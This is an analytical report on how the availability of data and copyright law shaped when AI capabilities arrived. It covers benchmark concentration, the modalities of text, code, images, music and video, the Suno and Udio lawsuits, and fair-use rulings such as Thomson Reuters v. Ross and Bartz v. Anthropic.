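Once a dataset becomes the standard test, researchers have a strong reason to keep using it. Koch, Denton and colleagues studied this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) using Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. More than half of 43,140 recorded uses involved datasets from twelve institutions.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

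G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n² × mean of x)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and n is the number of datasets. The team multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means papers use every dataset equally often, and 1 means they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task scored 0.60. A task with four datasets would get that score if one accounted for 70% of uses and the other three for 10% each.

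Koch and colleagues found that dataset use became more concentrated between 2015 and 2020, even after they allowed for the size and age of each research community. The rise was weaker in language research, where people more often built datasets for their own tasks. Vision researchers relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks, and only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on data made for that purpose. Koch and colleagues suggest that language data may be easier to collect and label, which would fit the early progress in that field, but they did not test the idea.

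Volunteers supply much of the catalogue, which covers recent papers better than old ones and leaves out the private data that companies train on. The study is good evidence about which tests academic researchers share, but much weaker evidence about the data used to train commercial models.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also narrowed the choice of methods. After 2013, publications on neural networks grew very rapidly while work on rival methods stayed flat, so the rivals' share of the field shrank. Earlier machine-learning papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could look good. Tables that reported only accuracy largely replaced those plots.

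If researchers gave up on methods that need few examples because leaderboards did not reward them, then some capabilities may seem limited by data partly because of how the field chose to measure progress. Besides benchmarks, Koch and Peterson cite graphics chips and the money and data of companies such as Google and Facebook as causes. A related paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other.

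The scores can mislead. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which the winner depended more on the choice of test set than on the method, and in which random variation between training runs was larger than the reported gains.

### Did the contests cause the progress?

Contests may partly record progress rather than cause it. AlexNet and the hidden Markov model both rested on designs that were decades old, and both needed faster computers, which no contest supplied. Sponsors also chose their tasks carefully. DARPA, for example, broke problems into pieces that looked attainable and measurable. Machine learning has done well in many of the fields that ran contests, partly because sponsors chose fields they thought were ready.

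The reply is less convincing about what researchers chose to work on. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning because of the stigma attached to it. That is one participant's judgement, and we can't know what would have happened without the 2012 ImageNet contest. But the speech contests of 1987 and 1988 similarly helped a method that linguists had dismissed gain acceptance.

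The organisers of the ImageNet contest supplied training data as well as ranking the teams. Researchers soon found that a network trained on ImageNet could learn other recognition tasks with a little fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The data would have made this possible even without the rankings.

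## Why did text, code and images come before music and video?

ImageNet's pictures came from the web, but people had to label each one. The text, image and song generators of the 2020s mostly learned from material people had put online for other reasons, often with captions or subtitles that could serve as labels.

The table compares six modalities. Choosing the "first strong" result is a matter of judgement, and for music the choice matters a good deal.

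| Modality | Size of the stock | How developers got it | Main owners | First strong laboratory result | First widely used product | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Over 250 billion web pages in Common Crawl; millions of books | Free download of a public crawl; pirate libraries for many books | Millions of writers, sites and publishers | GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 | Drafts and answers on almost any subject |
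| Code | 54 million public projects used for Codex | Copying from GitHub | Programmers and companies, often under open licences | Codex, 2021 | GitHub Copilot, 2021–2022 | Agents that write, run and repair programs |
| Images with captions | 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B | Links and captions taken from Common Crawl | Photographers, artists, shops, picture agencies | DALL-E, 2021 | DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Realistic pictures with readable lettering |
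| Speech with transcripts | 680,000 hours used for Whisper | Web audio that had subtitles or transcripts | Broadcasters, podcasters, people who upload videos | Microsoft's telephone system, 2016 | Voice search and Siri, 2008–2011 | Accurate transcription in dozens of languages |
| Music | 256 million tracks on Spotify | Downloads from YouTube and other sites; later, licences | Three companies own most of the best-known recordings | Jukebox, 2020, or MusicLM, 2023 | Suno and Udio, 2023–2024 | Complete songs with vocals |
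| Video | Roughly 14 billion videos on YouTube | Downloads from YouTube, stock libraries, licences | People who upload videos, studios, broadcasters | Make-A-Video, 2022, or Sora, 2024 | Runway, Sora and Veo, 2023–2025 | Realistic clips with matching speech and sound |

### Text and code

The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded the non-profit Common Crawl in 2007 so that people outside the big search companies could study the web. Its crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, and anyone can download the result. Common Crawl doesn't ask site owners for permission, but it skips sites that exclude its crawler in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers.

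OpenAI built most of GPT-3's training set from this archive in 2020. The team started with 45 terabytes of compressed text, trained a small model to pick out pages resembling text the team already considered good, and removed near-duplicates. This left 570 gigabytes, just over 1% of the starting amount but still about 410 billion tokens.

Books are useful training data because they contain long, connected passages. OpenAI trained its first GPT model, in 2018, on about 7,000 novels that their authors had posted online. Later developers turned to pirate libraries. One More Shot's *20 Million Songs Exposed in AI Training Data* cites a count by The Atlantic of more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research articles in datasets used for AI. Copyright covers most of those books, just as it covers songs, so a lack of copyright can't explain why text came early. The owners of text were numerous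 and scattered, and novelists did not begin suing OpenAI until 2023, after ChatGPT was in wide use.

Coding is an especially clear case of an AI capability that was limited by data. Programmers have used GitHub since 2008 to store code and work on it together. In 2020, OpenAI copied 54 million public projects from the site and kept 159 gigabytes of Python code to train Codex, its first strong coding model. It then tested the model on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, while GPT-3, which had essentially the same design, solved none. Starting from GPT-3's trained parameters made Codex's training faster but did not improve the final result.

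Most public code also carries an open licence, which allows reuse on conditions such as crediting the author. In November 2022, five months after Copilot went on general sale, programmers sued GitHub, OpenAI and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, arguing that Copilot violated those conditions.

### Captions and subtitles

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, but did not release the 400 million captioned pictures used to train it. A group of volunteers, who formed the German non-profit LAION, built an open replacement for that dataset. They searched Common Crawl for pictures with alt text, the short description that web designers add for blind readers and search engines. They then used CLIP to discard pairs whose caption and picture didn't match, which reduced about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion.

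LAION published the links and captions rather than the pictures, so each developer had to download the pictures from their original sites. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of the collection and released it in August 2022. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued within six months. In December 2023 LAION withdrew the dataset because Stanford researchers had found links in it to images of child sexual abuse, and it released a cleaned version the following year. The lawsuits and the withdrawal didn't delay the first image generators, because people were already using them.

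Speech recognition fits this pattern less well. Voice search and Siri were widely used years before Microsoft matched human transcribers on telephone calls, because a short command is much easier to recognise than a conversation. Both also came before anyone trained on web audio at scale, as OpenAI did in 2022 with Whisper, using 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. The team removed transcripts that appeared to be machine-generated so that Whisper would not learn other programs' mistakes. Whisper matched a model trained on audiobooks when tested on audiobooks, but made about 55% fewer errors on a variety of other tests. The web data made an existing capability more dependable with unfamiliar voices and noisy rooms.

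Recorded music is plentiful, and songs have lyrics and genre tags, but few come with a sentence describing how they sound. Google had to work around this gap for MusicLM, its 2023 music generator, by using a separate model that had learned loose links between 44 million recordings and whatever text accompanied them. To test MusicLM, Google paid musicians to write roughly 5,500 descriptions of how music sounded.

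### Long sequences and expensive pixels

A program that generates music has to produce every moment of a long signal, whereas one that transcribes speech turns a long signal into a short text. A CD stores 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second, so a four-minute song has over 10 million in each stereo channel. By comparison, GPT-3 could consider 2,048 tokens at once.

Jukebox, which OpenAI released in April 2020, dealt with this in stages:

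1. A compression model turned the sound into codes at three levels of detail. The coarsest level had about 344 codes per second.
2. A transformer learned to predict the coarse codes from the artist, genre and lyrics.
3. Two more models filled in the finer codes, and a decoder turned them back into sound.

Even the coarse version of a four-minute song contained about 83,000 codes, and the transformer could process only 8,192 of them at a time, or 24 seconds of music. The songs had recognisable singing and plausible styles, but OpenAI noted that they lacked larger structures such as repeating choruses. Generating one minute of music took around nine hours, which was too slow for a commercial product regardless of the law.

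An earlier OpenAI program, MuseNet, composed four-minute pieces for up to ten instruments in April 2019, the same year as GPT-2. It learned from MIDI files, which list the notes to play instead of recording the sound, so its sequences were short enough for a transformer. Music in a form about as compact as text therefore arrived at about the same time as text, which suggests that the length of audio recordings, more than other features of music, caused the delay.

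Better compression later shortened the audio sequences too. Meta's MusicGen, released in June 2023, represented each second of audio as 50 steps, with four codes in each, so a four-minute song would be 12,000 steps. A standard transformer compares every step with every other, so cutting 83,000 steps to 12,000 reduces comparisons almost 50-fold. Meta trained MusicGen on 20,000 hours of music that it owned or had licensed. The model made only instrumental music, but it shows that a developer with permission to use the music could build a decent generator within months of Google's.

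Video is far larger still. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames per second contains about 660 million colour values, compared with fewer than 800,000 in the pictures Stable Diffusion first produced. Developers compress video before training on it, but the model must still keep objects consistent from frame to frame. When OpenAI presented Sora in 2024, it showed the same scene from versions trained with a base amount of computing power, four times as much and 32 times as much. The version with the least computing power produced a shapeless blur, and the one with the most produced a convincing dog in the snow.

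Sora also relied on better labels, since OpenAI had a model write detailed captions for the training videos. Video owners have objected to the use of their work, as music owners have, so we can't tell from video's late arrival alone whether law or computing power delayed it. But the need for computing power would have been enough to put video last even if nobody had owned the videos.

### Google holds back and start-ups go ahead

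Music is the best test of legal protection because Universal, Sony and Warner own most of the recordings people know. They have plenty of money for lawyers and a long record of taking legal action, so if copyright can keep an AI capability from arriving, it should have done so with music generation.

Recordings were plentiful. Dataconomy puts Spotify's catalogue at 256 million tracks, and OpenAI trained Jukebox on 1.2 million songs collected from the web, then published the trained model. The record labels did not sue, perhaps because Jukebox did not threaten anyone's income.

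Google was more careful with MusicLM, which it trained on 280,000 hours of music. When it described the model in January 2023, it said it had no plans to release it, and its researchers cited the risk of misappropriating creative work. They had also checked for copying and found that about 1% of outputs approximately matched a training example when they prompted the model with part of that example. Google opened a limited public test in May, but the test version would not produce vocals or imitate named artists.

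Besides copyright law, Google had a commercial reason for caution, since YouTube needs the labels' music and Google needed their goodwill to keep it. Google's next music tool, in November 2023, could imitate nine singers who had agreed to take part. By mid-2024 the three big labels were negotiating with YouTube over licences for a song generator, according to *Music Industry Sues AI Startups*.

Start-ups had no such relationship to protect. Suno opened its website to the public in December 2023, and Udio, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, followed in April 2024. Both could produce songs with convincing vocals in under a minute. Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, told Rolling Stone that he probably would not have invested if the company had started out with record deals, because he thought it needed to build the product without those constraints.

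A hacker later revealed details of how Suno collected its data. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* lists the hours of audio in nine collections named in the company's code from 2023 and 2024. They add up to about 382,000 hours, or nearly 44 years. Around 70% came from two YouTube Music collections, which may overlap. The largest of the others, at 62,000 hours, came from the stock library Pond5.

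The leaked list's 382,000 hours would be under 6 million songs at four minutes each. Suno has told a court that it trained on "tens of millions of recordings", so the list probably covers only part of its collection. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built* reports that Suno also looked for unaccompanied singing to train on clean voices, tried to collect about a million hours of speech from podcasts, and used an outside company's network to get past YouTube's defences. Suno called the exposed code outdated and defended the training as fair use.

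### The labels sue

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. These were the first lawsuits against AI music generators, according to Insurance Journal (2024), and the labels asked for up to $150,000 a song. Insurance Journal reported 662 songs in the Suno case and 1,670 in the Udio case, though later court filings put the Suno number at 560. Neither company would disclose its training data, so the labels could only guess at what had been used and described the songs as examples.

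The labels accuse Suno and Udio of copying recordings to train their models. In the Suno case, they have so far not claimed that the generated songs are illegal copies, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. Suno and Udio reply that training is fair use. A California judge accepted that argument for Anthropic's training on books, partly because the model's output did not resemble the books. The labels hope to distinguish their case by arguing that generated songs compete with the recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* (2026).

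In September 2025 the labels added a claim that doesn't depend on what happened during training. They alleged that Suno used "stream ripping", which means saving a copy of audio that a site offers only for playback. YouTube hides the address of each media file with a changing code. US law forbids bypassing a technical control on *access* to a work, but not one that only prevents *copying*. Udio argued that YouTube's system only controlled copying, but in April 2026 a judge let Sony's claim proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports. Suno and Udio have since admitted using YT-DLP to get training audio from YouTube, but deny that this was illegal.

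During the case, Universal and Sony gained access to Suno's training data and searched it with audio fingerprinting, the technique phone apps use to identify songs. They found many of their recordings and asked to add more than 61,000 to the lawsuit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*. The judge refused in August 2026 and suggested a separate case. Sony had already responded to a similar refusal in the Udio case by filing a second suit over 30,117 recordings.

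### The settlements

Universal Music Group had already settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two companies announced a new service that would train on licensed music (Universal Music Group and Udio, 2025). In the meantime, Udio kept its existing generator running as a "walled garden", where users could still make songs but could no longer take them elsewhere (PPC Land, *Udio settles copyright lawsuit, partners with Universal Music Group*, 2025). Warner settled with Udio in November, leaving Sony as the only major label still suing it.

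Warner also settled with Suno that month. Suno promised to release licensed models in 2026, limit downloads and retire its old models. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, also wanted artists' names and voices to be used in new AI songs only if the artists opted in, according to TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*.

Suno released its licensed models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and shut down the older ones the same day. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" and used no data from Universal or Sony (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). Warner chose which of its recordings to provide. Suno had only begun adding music from BMG and had not yet added any from Believe, so Warner probably supplied most of the licensed recordings at launch. Boisvert notes in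 *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026) that neither Suno nor Warner has disclosed how many songs Warner supplied.

Suno says v6 beats its older models on every metric it has measured. If so, Suno improved its product despite losing access to two of the three largest catalogues. Brody attributed much of a model's quality to its design and to tuning it to users' preferences. He has a commercial reason to say so, since a company that needs recordings less can pay less for them. But his explanation is plausible, and because Suno changed the data, design and tuning all at once, v6's results don't show how much losing the recordings affected quality.

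### Does v6 still depend on the older recordings?

Universal and Sony sued Suno again nine days after the launch, over 60,202 recordings. At the maximum of $150,000 per recording, damages would be about $9 billion. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) describes the suit as mainly about recordings that the labels had found in the training data for earlier models, but the labels also argue that v6 does not break with those models.

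Universal Music and Sony Music say that Suno trained its older models on their recordings without permission, then trained v6 on songs that users had generated with those models and on signs of which songs people liked. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that the labels call this knowledge distillation. Through distillation, a new model can gain much of an older model's ability without being trained on the older model's data. Suno could have distilled v6 this way and still trained it "from scratch", which only means that v6 did not inherit the older models' parameters.

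Suno has confirmed part of this account. Its service makes two versions of each song, and the company told Music Business Worldwide that it learns from which version the user prefers. It said the "user data" behind v6 meant these preferences, not audio that users had uploaded. That answer does not rule out training on audio generated by the older models, and Suno's terms of service let it use generated songs to improve its models.

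Other reports suggest that it did use them. Schwarzkopp writes that Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said in a podcast that v6 built on the outputs of earlier versions. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports that the company's reply to the lawsuit mentions training on its community's creations as well as their preferences. Both are paraphrases in another language, and "building on" outputs could mean several things, so I would not treat either as an admission of distillation.

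The difference matters because preferences alone carry very little information. A choice between two songs conveys at most one bit, while a typical compressed file of a three-minute song contains about 23 million bits. A model could learn from millions of choices what listeners enjoy, but not what a particular recording sounds like. In practice the distinction is less clear, because developers usually tune a model on preferences by giving both of the compared songs to the model or to a second model that scores its output. The company's training records could show which audio v6 received and at what stage.

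If the labels are right about distillation, v6 is not evidence that a developer could reach this quality without their catalogues. Even if Suno used only users' preferences, it could collect them only because millions of people had used the older models. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026) counts over 55 million email addresses in data stolen from the company in November 2025, although many may belong to people who tried the service once. A new company that had complied with the labels' demands from the start would not have had this advantage.

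A US court is unlikely to settle any of this soon. Suno answered the second suit in October by pleading fair use and accusing the labels of misusing their copyrights to protect a monopoly. It then asked the judge to pause that suit until he rules on fair use in the first one. The main motions in the first suit are not due until June 2027 (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). In the Udio case, both sides were still gathering evidence in December 2026. A judge had ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of users' prompts and the resulting songs (Bot Mutiny, *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs*, 2026).

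In July 2026, a Munich court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Similar organisations in Denmark and Canada have also sued Suno, as has the publisher Round Hill Music, which says its damages could exceed $1 billion.

### Was music late?

Music generation products followed the popular image generators by about a year and a half. Music research was not late if Jukebox counts, since it came nine months before DALL-E. However, Jukebox seems too slow, and its output too loosely structured, to count as a strong result, so MusicLM is the fairer starting point. Suno launched publicly only 11 months after Google described MusicLM.

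Once the technology worked, legal caution delayed the product by roughly those 11 months at most, and some of that time went on ordinary engineering, including work on vocals, which Google had blocked in its public test. Legal caution could also have delayed the technology itself, if laboratories avoided music research for fear of lawsuits from the labels. This is hard to rule out, but there are simpler explanations. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alec Radford, who both worked on Jukebox, moved on to images, speech and language at OpenAI. Copyright owners might sue in those fields too, but the markets were far larger.

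Copyright had more influence on who built the product. Google had a working model first and held it back, while two small companies that had less to lose copied what they needed and took most of the market. The settlements also changed what users could do with the songs and who got paid for them, but by then the capability had spread widely. In their September complaint, Universal and Sony cited a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads in July 2026.

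Song generators would probably have arrived later if every developer had asked permission before training, though we can't say how much later. Meta's licensed model could already generate instrumental music in 2023. For songs with vocals, the closest we have to a precedent is Suno, which released v6 ten months after its deal with Warner. But Suno already had an experienced team, a large audience and several earlier models trained on nearly all available music.

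## Has copyright law delayed or prevented any AI capability?

The clearest case of copyright law ending an AI product is Ross Intelligence, a start-up whose search engine answered lawyers' questions in plain language. Ross shut down because of a copyright suit, whereas the music generators Suno and Udio stayed open while record labels sued them. Even in Ross's case, the law may not have delayed the capability, since other companies may have offered the same thing.

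### The four factors of fair use

US courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors together, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A use is "transformative" if it gives the work a new purpose or character, and a transformative use is more likely to be fair.
2. The nature of the original. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
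3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the original.

AI developers usually copy whole works for profit, which seems to weigh against fair use. They reply that nobody reads the copies, and that in 2015 an appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of books to build a search engine. The table shows which side each fair use factor favoured in the trial courts' main rulings on AI training.

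| Ruling | Purpose | Nature | Amount | Market | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*: training on books | Anthropic | Authors | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*: keeping a library of pirated books | Authors | Authors | Authors | Authors | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*: training on books | Meta | Authors | Meta | Meta, for lack of evidence against it | Yes |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: training on legal summaries | Thomson Reuters | Ross | Ross | Thomson Reuters | No |

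In every row, the winner on purpose also won on the market and won the case.

### Anthropic and Meta win on training

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in San Francisco that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was "exceedingly transformative". He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more writers.

Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had obtained the books. He allowed the company's buying and scanning of millions of printed books, but not its downloading of more than seven million pirated copies and keeping them as a permanent library.

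Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, the same books would have cost under $10 million. The ruling and settlement made piracy very expensive but left developers a fairly cheap legal way to train on printed books.

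Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta, which had trained its Llama models on pirated books. But Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because of what he called market dilution. A model that has learned from romance novels can produce any number of new ones, and readers may then buy fewer of the originals even if no new novel copies an old one. The thirteen authors suing Meta had barely raised this argument and had no evidence for it, so they lost.

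Both judges refused to treat authors' loss of licensing fees for AI training as market harm. Counting those fees would make the argument circular, since a developer who doesn't pay always deprives the owner of a fee. The judge in the Ross case disagreed, finding that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025). If other courts follow him, every licence that one AI company buys will weaken the fair use defence of companies that don't buy one.

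### How Ross trained its search engine

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judicial opinion, each linked to the relevant passage. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

Ross had about ten million opinions and needed examples showing which passages answer which questions. Westlaw refused to license its headnotes because Ross was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves describes what Ross did next in the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026):

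1. Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each starting with a legal question.
2. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes.
3. Under each question they put four to six passages from judicial opinions and labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. Ross trained its program on the memos, so that it learned which passages suit which questions.

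This gave Ross between 100,000 and 150,000 labelled passages. Its users saw only passages from public judicial opinions, never headnotes. The dispute was over Westlaw's curation of the opinions, whose raw text was freely available.

The cost of defending a copyright lawsuit closed Ross four years before any court found its training illegal. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down its platform in 2021, before any court had ruled on fair use. Ross cited the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury, but he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

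Bibas distinguished Ross from companies that had copied software to make compatible products. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that those companies had to copy in order to innovate, whereas Ross did not.

### The first appeals court ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the decision, becoming the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. The court kept its reasoning sealed at first, then published an opinion calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

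The judges found the headnotes original enough for copyright because editors had chosen the point, facts and wording of each one. On fair use, they treated training as a step towards a product that did much the same job as Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes them calling Ross's use "minimally transformative at best". Ross had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

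Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning threatens companies whose models produce text, pictures or music. The court's focus on the finished product is the part most likely to apply in cases against those companies. Record labels can use it against song generators, and newspapers can use it against chatbots that summarise the news.

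The Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours wide access to their work, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got "merger" wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under the merger doctrine, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, nobody can own the wording, because that would amount to owning the idea. The objection has some force, since Westlaw tells its editors to be brief and generally to follow the court's own language. But Bibas had limited his ruling to headnotes that clearly differed from the opinions and whose wording LegalEase had closely followed, so at least those headnotes could have been worded in more than one way.

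The ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large AI cases are in California and New York. The judges also stressed that Ross's program did not generate new text, though copyright lawyers expect other plaintiffs to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross has since asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). It has also said it intends to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

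### Did the Ross case delay AI legal research?

Any delay was probably short. Thomson Reuters had trained WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw, on its own headnotes, so a similar capability remained available after the lawsuit removed a competitor.

General language models then offered a way to do legal research without headnotes. In March 2023, about two years after Ross closed, the start-up Casetext launched CoCounsel, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that could search case law, review documents and draft memos. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext later that year for $650 million. Any delay caused by the lawsuit was therefore at most about two years, and probably less, because Ross would have needed something like GPT-4 to offer the same service, and the lawsuit did not affect when OpenAI finished GPT-4.

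Legal AI tools still needed legal data after general models arrived. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A reliable legal assistant has to look up real court opinions, but the legal research startup Ross Intelligence already had those, and their text was free to copy.

Ross could probably have avoided the headnotes as well. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* summarises Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross could have built its product from the opinions it already held. If a lawyer needed half an hour to write each question, 25,000 questions would have taken 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. That is a lot of work for a start-up, though several lawyers could have done it within a year or two.

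The effect on companies that never started is harder to measure. Several newer legal research companies backed Ross's appeal in a *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), so the case evidently worried firms besides Ross. But these companies were in business during the litigation, which suggests that fear of a lawsuit did not keep every company out of the market.

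Copyright may also increase the supply of useful data. Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case* describes a warning that publishers would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them freely. If so, a weaker law would help the first AI tools but leave later ones with fewer new examples. Westlaw might keep writing headnotes anyway, because it needs them for its own customers. According to Law360, Ross told the court that it had used only about 25,000 of the 28 million headnotes, fewer than one in a thousand.

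### The cases against OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling the case together with those brought by other news publishers and authors. The news publishers, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft have all asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The judge had not ruled by early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and no decision had been reported by early December.

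PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The figure supports OpenAI's claim that people don't use ChatGPT to read newspaper articles for free. But an answer can replace an article without repeating its wording, and the publishers also object to the copying that took place before anyone used the chatbot.

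The publishers also object to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches a document and gives it to the model to use in its answer, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. Rijo reports that it thinks training was probably fair use but reproducing fetched pages in answers probably is not. Such a ruling would leave the models' general abilities intact, but OpenAI would have to pay to reproduce fetched pages or remove that feature from its product.

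On 1 September 2026, the US government sided with OpenAI on training, apparently its first intervention in these cases, according to Claims Journal's *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) stresses the need for a competitive AI industry. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) quotes the department calling Chhabria's reasoning about market harm "deeply flawed". Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* points out that the filing treats training separately from what models later produce. OpenAI could therefore win on training and still be liable for some of ChatGPT's answers.

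The judge doesn't have to follow the department's advice. The US Copyright Office had supported the market dilution theory in a May 2025 report, though it conceded that this was "uncharted territory". Edward Lee, a law professor who has filed a brief on OpenAI's side, argues in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* that the theory is untested and unconstitutional. The theory would matter most for capabilities whose output competes with the training material, such as writing genre fiction, and least for those that serve a different market.

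The publishers say that OpenAI copied 10.8 million works. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 a work, damages would be $8.1 billion. The actual figure would probably be lower, because only works registered in time qualify and the court has already narrowed some claims. ChatGPT has been in public use for four years, so even a complete victory for the publishers would come too late to delay the abilities it launched with.

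### Do countries with permissive laws lead?

If copyright law determined which AI capabilities could exist, developers in countries with permissive laws should be ahead. Several countries have a statutory text and data mining exception, which permits copying for computer analysis.

| Place | Main rule | May companies train commercially without permission? | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Article 30-4, in force since 2019 | Yes, unless it would unreasonably harm the owner | No general right to refuse |
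| Singapore | Copyright Act 2021 | Yes, if they have lawful access to the work | No, not even by contract |
| European Union | Copyright directive of 2019 | Yes, if they have lawful access to the work | Yes, through an opt-out, except against research organisations |
| United Kingdom | Exception from 2014 | No, the exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| United States | Fair use | Depends on the case | No formal right to refuse |

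Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits copying when the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings a work expresses, and it lists data analysis as an example. Japanese officials have warned that the article may not cover training meant to make a model reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

Japan and Singapore permit AI training on copyrighted work more clearly than the United States does, yet American companies lead in general-purpose models. Chinese companies come next, and China has no specific exception for AI training. Permissive copyright law is therefore not enough to make a country the leader. Money, chips and researchers matter more, and Japanese companies also have far less text in their own language.

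We can't conclude much more than that from the comparison, because developers don't have to train in their own country. An American company could train in Japan and benefit from Japanese law without making Japan a leader. The largest companies have still done most of their training in the United States, presumably because they thought fair use was good enough, or that moving would not protect them from lawsuits where they sell their products.

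Getty Images' case against Stability AI in London shows that a strict copyright law may not cover training done in another country. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK. It then argued that the model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won permission to appeal.

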